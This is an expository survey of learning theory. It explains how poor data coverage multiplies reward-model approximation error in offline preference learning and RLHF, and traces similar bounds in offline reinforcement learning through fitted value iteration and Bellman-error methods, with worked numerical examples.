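# How data coverage multiplies reward approximation error in offline preference learning

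## Offline preference data, approximation error and coverage

Offline preference learning trains a policy from a fixed collection of human comparisons. A policy is a rule for producing responses to prompts, and in most current work it is a language model. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these marks to fit a reward model, which assigns a number to every prompt-response pair, and then adjust the policy until its responses score highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of this kind. It is offline when nobody collects new comparisons while the policy changes, and so nobody corrects the reward model on the responses that the policy starts to produce.

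*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which offline methods fail. A coverage failure occurs when the class of functions that the learner can fit contains the right one, but the data include too few examples of what a good policy would do. Fixing it takes more data or different data. A misspecification failure occurs when the data are adequate but the class lacks the right function, so the learner needs a richer class. Current theory does not fully characterize how the errors interact when both failures occur together, but it is well understood that, in the standard bounds, poor coverage multiplies approximation error rather than adding to it. For example, a reward model with an average error of 0.1 on the data can have an error of 1 on the responses that the trained policy gives.

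### From comparisons to a policy

A prompt $x$ comes from a distribution $\rho$, and a policy $\pi$ assigns to each prompt a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ over responses $a$. Developers sample two responses $a$ and $b$ to each prompt, typically from a language model already trained on example responses, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. The sampled prompts and responses follow the data distribution $\mu$. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the more general case in which annotators compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and the two trajectories in a pair may come from different distributions.

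Nearly all of the theory assumes that the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. There is a true reward $r^*$, which nobody observes, and the probability that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.8 gives 69%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Zhan and colleagues allow any increasing function in place of $\sigma$.

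Only differences between rewards enter this formula, so comparisons cannot determine the level of the reward. Adding a term to $r^*$ that depends only on the prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, point out that such a term also leaves the optimal policy unchanged under the usual training objective. This ambiguity is harmless here because competing policies answer the same prompts, so the term cancels in the difference between their values. The shape of $\sigma$ matters more because it flattens at both ends. A reward gap of 6 and a gap of 7 produce almost the same choices, so bounds on the error of the fitted reward carry a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

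The learner has a reward class $\mathcal{R}$, for instance all the functions that a neural network of a given architecture can compute, and picks the member under which the recorded choices are most probable:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(x, a_+, a_-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,a_+) - r(x,a_-)\big),$$

where $a_+$ is the preferred response and $a_-$ the other one. An optimizer then looks for the policy with the highest expected fitted reward. In practice developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard distance-like quantity between probability distributions. The result is the learned policy $\hat\pi$.

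The goal is a policy with high expected true reward, $J(\pi) = E_\pi[r^*]$, where the expectation is over prompts and the policy's responses. The regret of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is a comparator policy. The comparator is often the optimal policy, but if the data contain almost no examples of what the optimal policy does, a comparator with lower expected reward may be the only one that any method could match.

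### Estimation error and approximation error

Let $r^\circ$ be the member of the reward class that comes closest to $r^*$. The error of the fitted reward then splits in two:

$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - r^\circ) + (r^\circ - r^*).$$

The difference between $\hat r$ and $r^\circ$ is estimation error, which exists because the sample is finite and shrinks as the sample grows. The difference between $r^\circ$ and $r^*$ is approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. When the class contains $r^*$, the approximation error is zero and the class is called realizable. Zhan and colleagues assume realizability for their reward class. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes it for a class of policies, which is equivalent in that paper's setting. An agnostic analysis drops the assumption. The term comes from supervised learning, where the goal is to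 do nearly as well as the best member of a class that may not contain an optimum (Li, 2025, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*).

The two errors behave differently under a change of distribution, and a result on ordinary regression makes this visible. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, fit a function by least squares to $n$ examples from one distribution and test it on another. No input is more than $C_\infty$ times as likely in testing as in training, and some member of the finite class $\mathcal{F}$ lies within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of the truth everywhere. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared test error is at most of the order of

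$$C_\infty\,\varepsilon_\infty^2 \;+\; C_\infty\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The factor $C_\infty$ multiplies both terms. In the statistical term, the shift makes the sample effectively $C_\infty$ times smaller, which a larger sample can offset. The misspecification term doesn't depend on $n$, so more data doesn't shrink it. Amortila and colleagues prove that least squares can actually incur the factor in this term, even with unlimited data. With $C_\infty = 100$ and $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.05$, the fitted function has a root-mean-square test error of almost 0.5 on some problems, although the class contains a function that is never wrong by more than 0.05.

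### Three norms for the approximation error

"Closest to $r^*$" has no meaning until someone chooses a norm, and the bounds in this literature use three.

The mean-square error under the data distribution is the most common:

$$\varepsilon_\mu^2 = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} E_{\mu}\big[(r - r^*)^2\big].$$

Lee and colleagues define their misspecification error this way, without taking the root. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the same expectation, taken separately for each prompt, to measure the error of an already trained reward model. Some papers use $\varepsilon$ for the square and others for the root, so a bound of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ in one paper and $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ in another can be the same bound. In what follows, $\varepsilon$ is always the root. The norm gives little weight to errors on rare responses. For example, an error of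 1 on a response that makes up one part in ten thousand of the data contributes only 0.01 to the root-mean-square error. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, note that pairwise labels do not usually reveal the error, since its definition involves the unobserved $r^*$.

The worst-case error, or $L_\infty$ error, is

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sup_{x,a} |r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)|.$$

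Besides Amortila and colleagues, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses this norm, for decision problems with one action per context. $\varepsilon_\infty$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon_\mu$ and can be far larger. Assuming that $\varepsilon_\infty$ is small is a strong assumption, because the error must be small even on responses that never appear in the data. But it guarantees that at least one member of the class stays accurate whichever responses the policy chooses, which a small $\varepsilon_\mu$ does not.

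Comparisons call for a third norm, the error in reward differences. Huang, Zhan and colleagues state their estimation bound in this form. With $\Delta = r - r^*$ and both responses sampled independently from the data distribution,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}^2 = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} E_{x,a,b}\big[(\Delta(x,a) - \Delta(x,b))^2\big].$$

For two independent draws from one distribution, the expected squared difference is twice the variance. The square of this norm is therefore twice the mean-square error that remains after subtracting from $\Delta$ its average on each prompt. The norm never exceeds $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon_\mu$, and it can be zero even when $\varepsilon_\mu$ is large. This happens, for example, when a class captures the exact reward gaps between responses to every prompt but not which prompts are hard.

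The choice of norm also determines which function is $r^\circ$. With unlimited comparisons, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the class whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. If the class does not contain $r^*$, this member might not minimize any of the three errors above.

### Coverage coefficients

A coverage coefficient is a number for how much larger an error can be under a policy than under the data distribution. The crudest version is the largest density ratio,

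$$C_\infty^\pi = \sup_{x,a} \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}.$$

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) calls a finite bound on this ratio over all prompts and responses "global coverage", and ranks it as the strongest coverage condition. A single response can make the bound enormous. The bound also grows quickly with length, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. If a policy has a ratio of 1.1 on each of 100 tokens, its ratio on the full text is about 13,800.

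Averaging the ratio over the policy's own responses gives a gentler coefficient:

$$C^\pi = E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right] = E_\mu\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

The last expression uses the χ² divergence, the mean squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. (Some authors include a factor of ½ in its definition and write $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$.) $C^\pi$ equals 1 when the policy matches the data distribution, and it never exceeds $C_\infty^\pi$. Huang, Block and colleagues mention softmax policies, whose probabilities are normalized exponentials, as a case where $C_\infty^\pi$ can be exponentially large while $C^\pi$ stays close to constant. Both coefficients are forms of concentrability, which is coverage defined through density ratios.

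So far the prompts have had the same distribution in training and in use. Tang and colleagues allow this distribution to change and show that $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ for the joint distribution of prompts and responses is at most the product of two factors, one for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in responses. A reward model trained on coding questions and then applied to medical ones thus has a coverage problem even before the policy changes.

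Density ratios ignore the reward class, and that can make them needlessly large. Suppose every reward in the class is linear, $r(x,a) = \langle \phi(x,a), \theta \rangle$, with a known feature vector $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. Two responses with the same features then get the same reward, and data on one serve for the other. Feature coverage takes advantage of this. In the form that Zhan and colleagues give it,

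$$C_{\text{lin}} = \big\| E_{a \sim \pi,\, b \sim \nu}[\phi(x,a) - \phi(x,b)] \big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\nu$ is a fixed reference distribution and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the data. The norm measures how far the policy shifts the average features, and it weights each direction by how little the data vary along it. The coefficient can be small for a policy whose responses never occur in the dataset, as long as their features lie in directions that the dataset explores. Zhan and colleagues derive the corresponding error bound for a true reward that is itself linear, and the derivation does not reach any part of $r^*$ outside the class.

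The same idea works for classes that are not linear. Zhan and colleagues take the supremum, over the rewards $r$ in the class, of the ratio

$$\frac{E_{a \sim \pi,\, b \sim \nu}\big[(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)) - (r(x,a) - r(x,b))\big]}{\sqrt{E_{x,a,b \sim \mu}\big[\big((r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)) - (r(x,a) - r(x,b))\big)^2\big]}}.$$

They write it for trajectories, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) restates it for prompts and responses as above. The numerator is positive when $r$ undervalues the policy relative to the reference, and the coefficient is zero if the supremum is negative. When the reference is the data distribution, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest density ratio. It reaches that value in the worst case, such as when the class contains every possible function, but can be much lower for a smaller class. Like $C_{\text{lin}}$, it is already on the scale of $\sqrt{C}$,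 so it appears in a regret bound without another square root.

Each of these coefficients is defined for a single policy. Single-policy coverage requires the coefficient to be moderate for the comparator $\pi^*$, while uniform coverage requires it to be moderate for every policy the learner might output, which for the average ratio means a bound on $\max_\pi C^\pi$. Uniform coverage is a much stronger requirement. If a prompt has $K$ possible responses and the learner may output any policy, the uniform coefficient for that prompt is at least $K$, because some response has probability $1/K$ or less in the data, and $K$ is extremely large for a language model. (Huang, Block and colleagues use "uniform" differently, for the largest density ratio of a single policy.) Huang, Zhan and colleagues call single-policy concentrability the gold standard of offline reinforcement learning, since a method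 that needs nothing more competes with every policy that the data cover well.

### Where the multiplier comes from

Let $\Delta = \hat r - r^*$ be the error of the fitted reward. The data control its mean square under $\mu$, and the question is how large it can be under some other policy $\pi$. Rewrite the expectation under $\pi$ as a weighted expectation under $\mu$ and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

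$$E_\pi|\Delta| \;=\; E_\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|\Delta|\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{E_\mu\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^{2}\right]}\,\sqrt{E_\mu[\Delta^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{C^\pi \cdot E_\mu[\Delta^2]}.$$

Tang and colleagues use this same step to prove their bound for reward shift in RLHF, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove the analogue for reward differences, in which one response comes from $\pi$ and the other from the data. The root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ is at most the approximation error plus the estimation error, both in the norm of $\mu$, so $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ multiplies both. The term $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon_\mu$ remains after the estimation error vanishes.

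The inequality is tight when $|\Delta|$ is proportional to $\pi/\mu$, that is, when the fitted reward is most wrong where the policy has moved furthest from the data. An error spread evenly over all responses would need no multiplier, since $E_\pi|\Delta|$ can never exceed the largest value of $|\Delta|$. But fitting to the data does not ensure an even spread, because errors on rare responses add little to the training loss. The factor is not an artefact of the proof, since Huang, Block and colleagues show that for any method that has only an imperfect reward model and a base policy to work with, there are problems on which the regret is at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error.

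Regret involves two policies, so the bound has to apply twice. Add and subtract the fitted rewards of both:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{E_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r]}_{\text{error under the comparator}} + \underbrace{E_{\pi^*}[\hat r] - E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]}_{\text{optimization gap}} + \underbrace{E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]}_{\text{error under the learned policy}}.$$

If $\hat\pi$ maximizes the fitted reward over a set of policies that includes $\pi^*$, the optimization gap is zero or negative. (With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ it is at most $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the starting model.) Cauchy-Schwarz takes care of the two errors, and

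$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\big)\,\sqrt{E_\mu[\Delta^2]}.$$

The coefficient of the comparator depends on the data and a policy that one can name in advance. The coefficient of $\hat\pi$ also depends on the errors that the bound is meant to control, because $\hat\pi$ depends on $\hat r$. Without further information, an analyst has to replace $C^{\hat\pi}$ by its maximum over all candidate policies, so plain maximization needs uniform coverage. The worst case is plausible because the optimizer searches for responses with high $\hat r$, and a response can score high either because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives several two-action examples in which the planner ends up on the branch where its model is optimistic.

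A method that does without uniform coverage must prevent large positive errors under the learned policy. Pessimism does this by scoring each policy under the least favourable reward consistent with the data, and a χ² divergence penalty does it by penalizing $C^{\hat\pi}$ directly. Neither removes the error under the comparator. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* isolates this error in one of its two-action examples. A safe action succeeds with probability 0.5 and a risky one with probability 0.9, but the model assigns the risky one a success probability of 0.1. The maximizer therefore chooses the safe action, where the model's predictions are exactly right, and loses 0.4 relative to the comparator, which takes the risky action. The coverage coefficient is 1 for the maximizer and infinite for the comparator.

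### Two responses

Maximizing the fitted reward can fail even when the comparator has excellent coverage. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, and 99% of the responses in the data are A and 1% are B. The true rewards are $r^*(A) = 0.8$ and $r^*(B) = 0$. The fitted model is exact on A but gives B a reward of 1. Its root-mean-square error under the data is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 1^2} = 0.1$, which looks small.

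| Policy | Average ratio $C^\pi$ | Largest ratio $C_\infty^\pi$ | Bound $\sqrt{C^\pi} \times 0.1$ | Actual error $E_\pi\lvert\Delta\rvert$ | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 1.82 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Always B | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The maximizer selects "always B" and loses 0.8 against the comparator "always A". In the regret split, the error under the comparator is 0, the optimization gap is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, and the error under the learned policy is 1. A bound with only the comparator's coefficient would give about 0.10, which is below the actual regret of 0.8. The bound with both coefficients gives 1.10, which is valid but loose. The mixed policy in the middle row loses only 0.08 of true reward, although its largest density ratio is 10, so its average ratio of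 1.82 better indicates its risk.

Making B rarer reduces the reward model's error on the data but doesn't improve the policy that maximizes the learned reward. If B makes up a share $p$ of the responses, the root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{p}$ and the coverage coefficient $C$ of "always B" is $1/p$, so $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ is always 1. When one response in a million is B, the error is 0.001, but the maximizer still loses 0.8.

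Comparisons would correct this model if the class allowed it, since with 1% of B about 2% of the pairs set A against B, and annotators choose A in 69% of those. Suppose, however, that every reward in the class rates B at least 0.2 above A, as could happen if the class can only reward length and B is the longer response. Maximum likelihood then moves the predicted gap as close to the true one as the class permits and stops at 0.2. The fitted model predicts that A wins 45% of the time, and a billion further comparisons leave that figure where it is. With the level set so that A gets 0.8, this is the model in the table. (Lowering both rewards by 0.01 would bring the root-mean-square error down to 0.0995, the approximation error $\varepsilon_\mu$ of the class, without changing a single predicted preference.)

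Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a similar-looking case with a different cause. Their class contains the true reward and one rival, which disagree only about two responses that each have probability $1/(2n)$ in a dataset of $n$ comparisons. With constant probability, neither response appears, so the two rewards fit the data equally well, and a learner that chooses the rival will prefer a worthless response to a common one worth ½. For any fixed data distribution, enough further comparisons would include one of the rare responses and rule out the rival. In the example with A and B, the data already include the decisive comparisons, but the reward class is too limited to make use of them.

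## Approximate value functions in offline reinforcement learning

Bounds that multiply a coverage coefficient by an approximation error appeared in the theory of multi-step control problems before anyone fitted reward models to comparisons of text. In these problems the learner observes rewards directly and must approximate the long-run value of each action. The early bounds hold only when the data cover every policy the algorithm might produce. Later methods need data that cover only one comparator policy, but their guarantees also define approximation error differently, and much of the old multiplier reappears in the new definition.

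### Value functions and the inherent Bellman error

In a Markov decision process, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a random next state $s'$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. $J(\pi)$ is now the expected discounted sum of rewards from following $\pi$ from the start state $s_0$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$, and $Q^*$ is this function for the optimal policy. The dataset consists of tuples $(s,a,r,s')$ whose state-action pairs follow the data distribution $\mu$.

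The Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}$ takes a guess $f$ at the value function and looks one step ahead with it:

$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\Big].$$

$Q^*$ is the only function that this operation leaves unchanged. A second operator, $\mathcal{T}^\pi$, averages over the actions of a fixed policy $\pi$ instead of taking the maximum, and leaves only $Q^\pi$ unchanged.

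A learner with a restricted class $\mathcal{F}$ of value functions usually cannot represent $\mathcal{T}f$ exactly, so it fits the closest member of the class. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, measure the resulting misfit by the inherent Bellman error. Let $\|h\|_\mu$ be the root-mean-square size of a function $h$ under the data, and let $D_\mu(h)$ be the distance in this norm from $h$ to the closest member of the class. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance for any Bellman image:

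$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} D_\mu(\mathcal{T}f).$$

A class with $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}} = 0$ is Bellman complete. If $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so $\mathcal{T}f$ is the reward function for every $f$, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ reduces to $\varepsilon_\mu$, the approximation error of a reward class. When $\gamma > 0$, completeness is a much stronger property than realizability.

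A problem with two states and one action shows why it is not enough for the class to contain the right function. Both states lead to state 2 and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The class contains the functions that assign $w$ to state 1 and $2w$ to state 2, for any number $w$, so $w=0$ is right. The data contain both states equally often. One application of the Bellman operator gives both states the value $2\gamma w$, and the least-squares fit to this target has parameter $\tfrac{6}{5}\gamma w$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each round multiplies $w$ by 1.08, so 100 rounds enlarge an initial error about 2,200 times. There is no sampling error, and coverage is excellent, because no policy visits either state more than twice as often as the data do. But the inherent Bellman error is infinite, since the misfit grows in proportion to $w$. Munos and Szepesvári explain that they do not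 use the ordinary distance between a target function and the class because of counterexamples of this kind, published in the mid-1990s by Baird and by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

Chen and Jiang (2019) point out in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that adding functions to a class never harms realizability but can destroy completeness, because the class must then also contain the Bellman images of the new functions. A richer value class may therefore increase $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$, whereas a richer reward class can only reduce $\varepsilon_\mu$.

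### Fitted value iteration

Each round of fitted value iteration starts with $V_k$, the current guess at the value of each state. The algorithm estimates $\mathcal{T}V_k$ at a sample of states from $\mu$, then takes the member of the class closest to these estimates as $V_{k+1}$. After $K$ rounds, the learned policy $\pi_K$ acts greedily, taking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next value according to $V_K$. Munos and Szepesvári assume a simulator that can generate transitions from any state. An offline learner has no simulator, but errors accumulate in the same way.

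Once the number of samples and rounds is large enough, their bound is, up to an arbitrarily small term,

$$\|V^* - V^{\pi_K}\|_{p,\rho} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; C_{\rho,\mu}^{1/p}\; \varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE},p}.$$

Here $\rho$ is a distribution over the states where performance matters, such as the start states, $p \ge 1$ is the exponent of the norm in which the algorithm fits its functions, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE},p}$ is the inherent Bellman error in that norm under $\mu$. The first factor is 180 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 19,800 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

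Least squares corresponds to $p=2$ and gives a multiplier of $\sqrt{C}$. A larger $p$ shrinks the multiplier towards 1, but it also raises the norm of the misfit towards its maximum over all states. Suppose the coverage coefficient is 10,000, and the misfit is 1 on states that make up one ten-thousandth of the data and zero elsewhere. For $p=2$ the norm is 0.01 and the multiplier is 100, and for $p=4$ the norm is 0.1 and the multiplier is 10. Their product is 1 for every $p$. As $p$ goes to infinity, the coverage coefficient drops out and the bound becomes the older maximum-norm bound. Munos introduced the weighted norms in 2003 for finite state spaces, and the 2008 paper extends them to infinite state spaces and finite samples.

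The coefficient itself compares the data with every distribution of states that the agent could bring about:

$$c(m) = \sup_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m} \left\| \frac{d(\rho P^{\pi_1} P^{\pi_2} \cdots P^{\pi_m})}{d\mu} \right\|_\infty, \qquad C_{\rho,\mu} = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{m \ge 1} m\,\gamma^{m-1} c(m).$$

$P^\pi$ moves a distribution of states one step forward under $\pi$, so $c(m)$ is the largest density ratio that any sequence of $m$ policies can produce. The weights in the sum add up to 1, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the average $m$ is 19. The original definition takes the supremum over all policies and allows a different one at each step. This is a far more demanding condition than coverage of the states reachable under optimal policies, which is how *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the coefficient.

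A simple sufficient condition is that no transition has a density above $C_\mu$ relative to $\mu$. Noisy systems can satisfy this with a moderate constant, but deterministic ones often can't. Writing text token by token is deterministic, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. $C_\mu$ is then at least the reciprocal of the rarest text's probability under the data distribution.

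Chen and Jiang show that such problems can be hard even when the data is well chosen. They use a tree of depth $H$ in which every action leads to a new branch and one of the $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ leaves gives slightly more reward than the others. A learner needs a number of samples exponential in $H$, even if it can choose its own data distribution and has realizable and complete function classes. Under any distribution, some leaf has a probability of at most $|\mathcal{A}|^{-H}$, so with two actions and 20 steps the coefficient is at least about a million. They also describe a family of problems where the coefficient stays moderate, in which the agent sees images that depend on a small number of hidden states. For these problems, some data distribution has a coefficient equal to the number of hidden states times the number of actions. With 100 positions on a grid and four actions this is 400,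 however many different images there are.

### Why greedy updates involve every policy

The supremum over policies enters through the way that regression errors pass from one round to the next. Let $e_k = \mathcal{T}V_k - V_{k+1}$ be the error of round $k$. Because the Bellman operator contains a maximum, it does not transmit errors linearly, but Munos and Szepesvári bracket it between two linear operators:

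$$\gamma P^{\pi_k}(V^* - V_k) + e_k \;\le\; V^* - V_{k+1} \;\le\; \gamma P^{\pi^*}(V^* - V_k) + e_k .$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the maximum in $\mathcal{T}V_k$ is at least as large as the term for the optimal policy's action. The left-hand inequality holds because the action chosen by the greedy policy $\pi_k$ attains the maximum in $\mathcal{T}V_k$, while its term in $\mathcal{T}V^*$ is at most the maximum there.

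Applying the inequalities round after round expresses the final error through the errors of all earlier rounds. On the right, only powers of $P^{\pi^*}$ act on $e_k$, so only the optimal policy appears. On the left, the factor in front of $e_k$ is

$$\gamma^{K-k-1}\, P^{\pi_{K-1}} P^{\pi_{K-2}} \cdots P^{\pi_{k+1}} .$$

This averages the error of round $k$ over the states that an agent reaches by following each of the later greedy policies for one step. Turning the error of $V_K$ into lost reward adds the last greedy policy:

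$$V^* - V^{\pi_K} \;\le\; \gamma\,(I - \gamma P^{\pi_K})^{-1}\big(P^{\pi^*} - P^{\pi_K}\big)(V^* - V_K).$$

The inverse sums over all future steps of $\pi_K$, so even the terms with $\pi^*$ begin in states that the learned policy has reached.

Each greedy policy in these products depends on the regression errors of earlier rounds, so a bound derived before seeing the data has to cover the worst sequence of policies. $C^{\hat\pi}$ poses the same problem in the one-step case, but $K$ rounds produce a sequence of $K$ unknown policies instead of the single one produced by maximizing over responses. The maximum norm avoids this problem because an average over states never exceeds the maximum, whichever policies determine the average.

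Chen and Jiang give a compact version. They call a distribution admissible if some policy, possibly a different one at each step, produces it after some number of steps, and they assume that the density ratio of every admissible distribution to $\mu$ is at most a constant, here $C_{\text{all}}$. A root-mean-square error under $\mu$ can then grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}}$ under any policy. For fitted Q-iteration, which is the same algorithm with action values, the bound with unlimited data and rounds is

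$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}}\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because Bellman errors accumulate into an error in the value function, and the other because value errors accumulate into lost reward. With $\gamma = 0$, the right-hand side is $2\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}}\,\varepsilon_\mu$, the one-step bound for plain maximization under uniform coverage.

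### Minimizing the Bellman error directly

A learner can also skip the iterations and look for a function with a small Bellman error $f - \mathcal{T}f$. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits, with later visits discounted, and let $f(s_0,\pi)$ be the value that $f$ assigns to $\pi$ at the start. For any $f$ and $\pi$,

$$f(s_0,\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, E_{d^\pi}\big[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\big].$$

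Using this identity once for the greedy policy $\pi_f$ and once for the comparator gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \frac{E_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathcal{T}f - f] + E_{d^{\pi_f}}[f - \mathcal{T}f]}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}}}{1-\gamma}\,\|f - \mathcal{T}f\|_\mu .$$

This is the regret split for reward models, with Bellman errors in place of reward errors. The bound no longer includes the greedy policies of the intermediate rounds, but it still includes $\pi_f$. Because the data determine $\pi_f$, the bound still requires uniform coverage.

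*Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) proves loss bounds that grow linearly with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ for two methods that estimate forms of the Bellman error. The bound for fitted Q-iteration grows quadratically, a difference of a factor of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar linear bound for problems with exactly $H$ steps, where the loss is at most $2H\sqrt{C}$ times the root mean squared Bellman error.

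Estimating the Bellman error from data is harder than it looks. Each tuple contains only one next state, and the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the observed target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a')$ equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. Minimizing it favours functions that vary little across possible next states, even with unlimited data. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, correct for this by subtracting the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. The variance cancels, and the expected objective is

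$$\mathcal{M}(f) = \|f - \mathcal{T}f\|_\mu^2 \;-\; D_\mu(\mathcal{T}f)^2 .$$

They use the version with $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ to evaluate a series of policies from a single recorded trajectory of length $N$, so their learner is truly offline. The policy improves at the rate $N^{-1/4}$, up to a limit that depends on how nearly the class is closed under the policies' evaluation operators. Their coverage condition again applies to all policies, including those that change over time.

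For a complete class the subtracted term is zero. For an incomplete class, it removes some of the error that the learner ought to minimize, and a function with a large Bellman error can look good. Let $f^\circ$ be the member of the class with the smallest Bellman error under $\mu$. With unlimited data the minimizer $\hat f$ satisfies $\mathcal{M}(\hat f) \le \mathcal{M}(f^\circ)$, and therefore

$$\|\hat f - \mathcal{T}\hat f\|_\mu^2 \;\le\; \|f^\circ - \mathcal{T}f^\circ\|_\mu^2 + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}^2 .$$

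The first term on the right vanishes if the class contains $Q^*$, and the second one may remain. Both are errors under the data, and $\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}}$ multiplies the root of their sum in the regret bound. (Disagreement-based regression, which Amortila and colleagues use instead of least squares, removes the corresponding factor from a single fit.)

### Value estimates without completeness

Completeness cannot be dropped in general. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would not suffice even with good coverage. In 2021, Foster and others proved a lower bound in which the required number of samples is exponential even though the distribution shift looks benign. Zanette (2022) discusses this bound in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* and then asks what happens between this extreme and a complete class when estimating the value of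 one fixed policy $\pi$.

The standard bound for this task has an error floor of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C$ refers to $\pi$ alone. Zanette observes that $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ is a supremum over the whole class, including functions that the data would rule out. He replaces it with a ratio,

$$\beta = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\, \inf_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\|g - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_\mu}{\|f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_\mu},$$

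which is the largest fraction of a function's Bellman error that the class fails to capture. It lies between 0 and 1. If the class contains $Q^\pi$ and data are unlimited, the minimizer of $\mathcal{M}$ has a Bellman error no larger than its own uncaptured part, which is at most $\beta$ times that same Bellman error. For $\beta < 1$ this is possible only if the error is zero. With $n$ samples, the estimate is off by at most about

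$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Incompleteness therefore slows learning down without leaving a permanent error. For $\beta = 0.7$ the bound is about three times larger than for a complete class.

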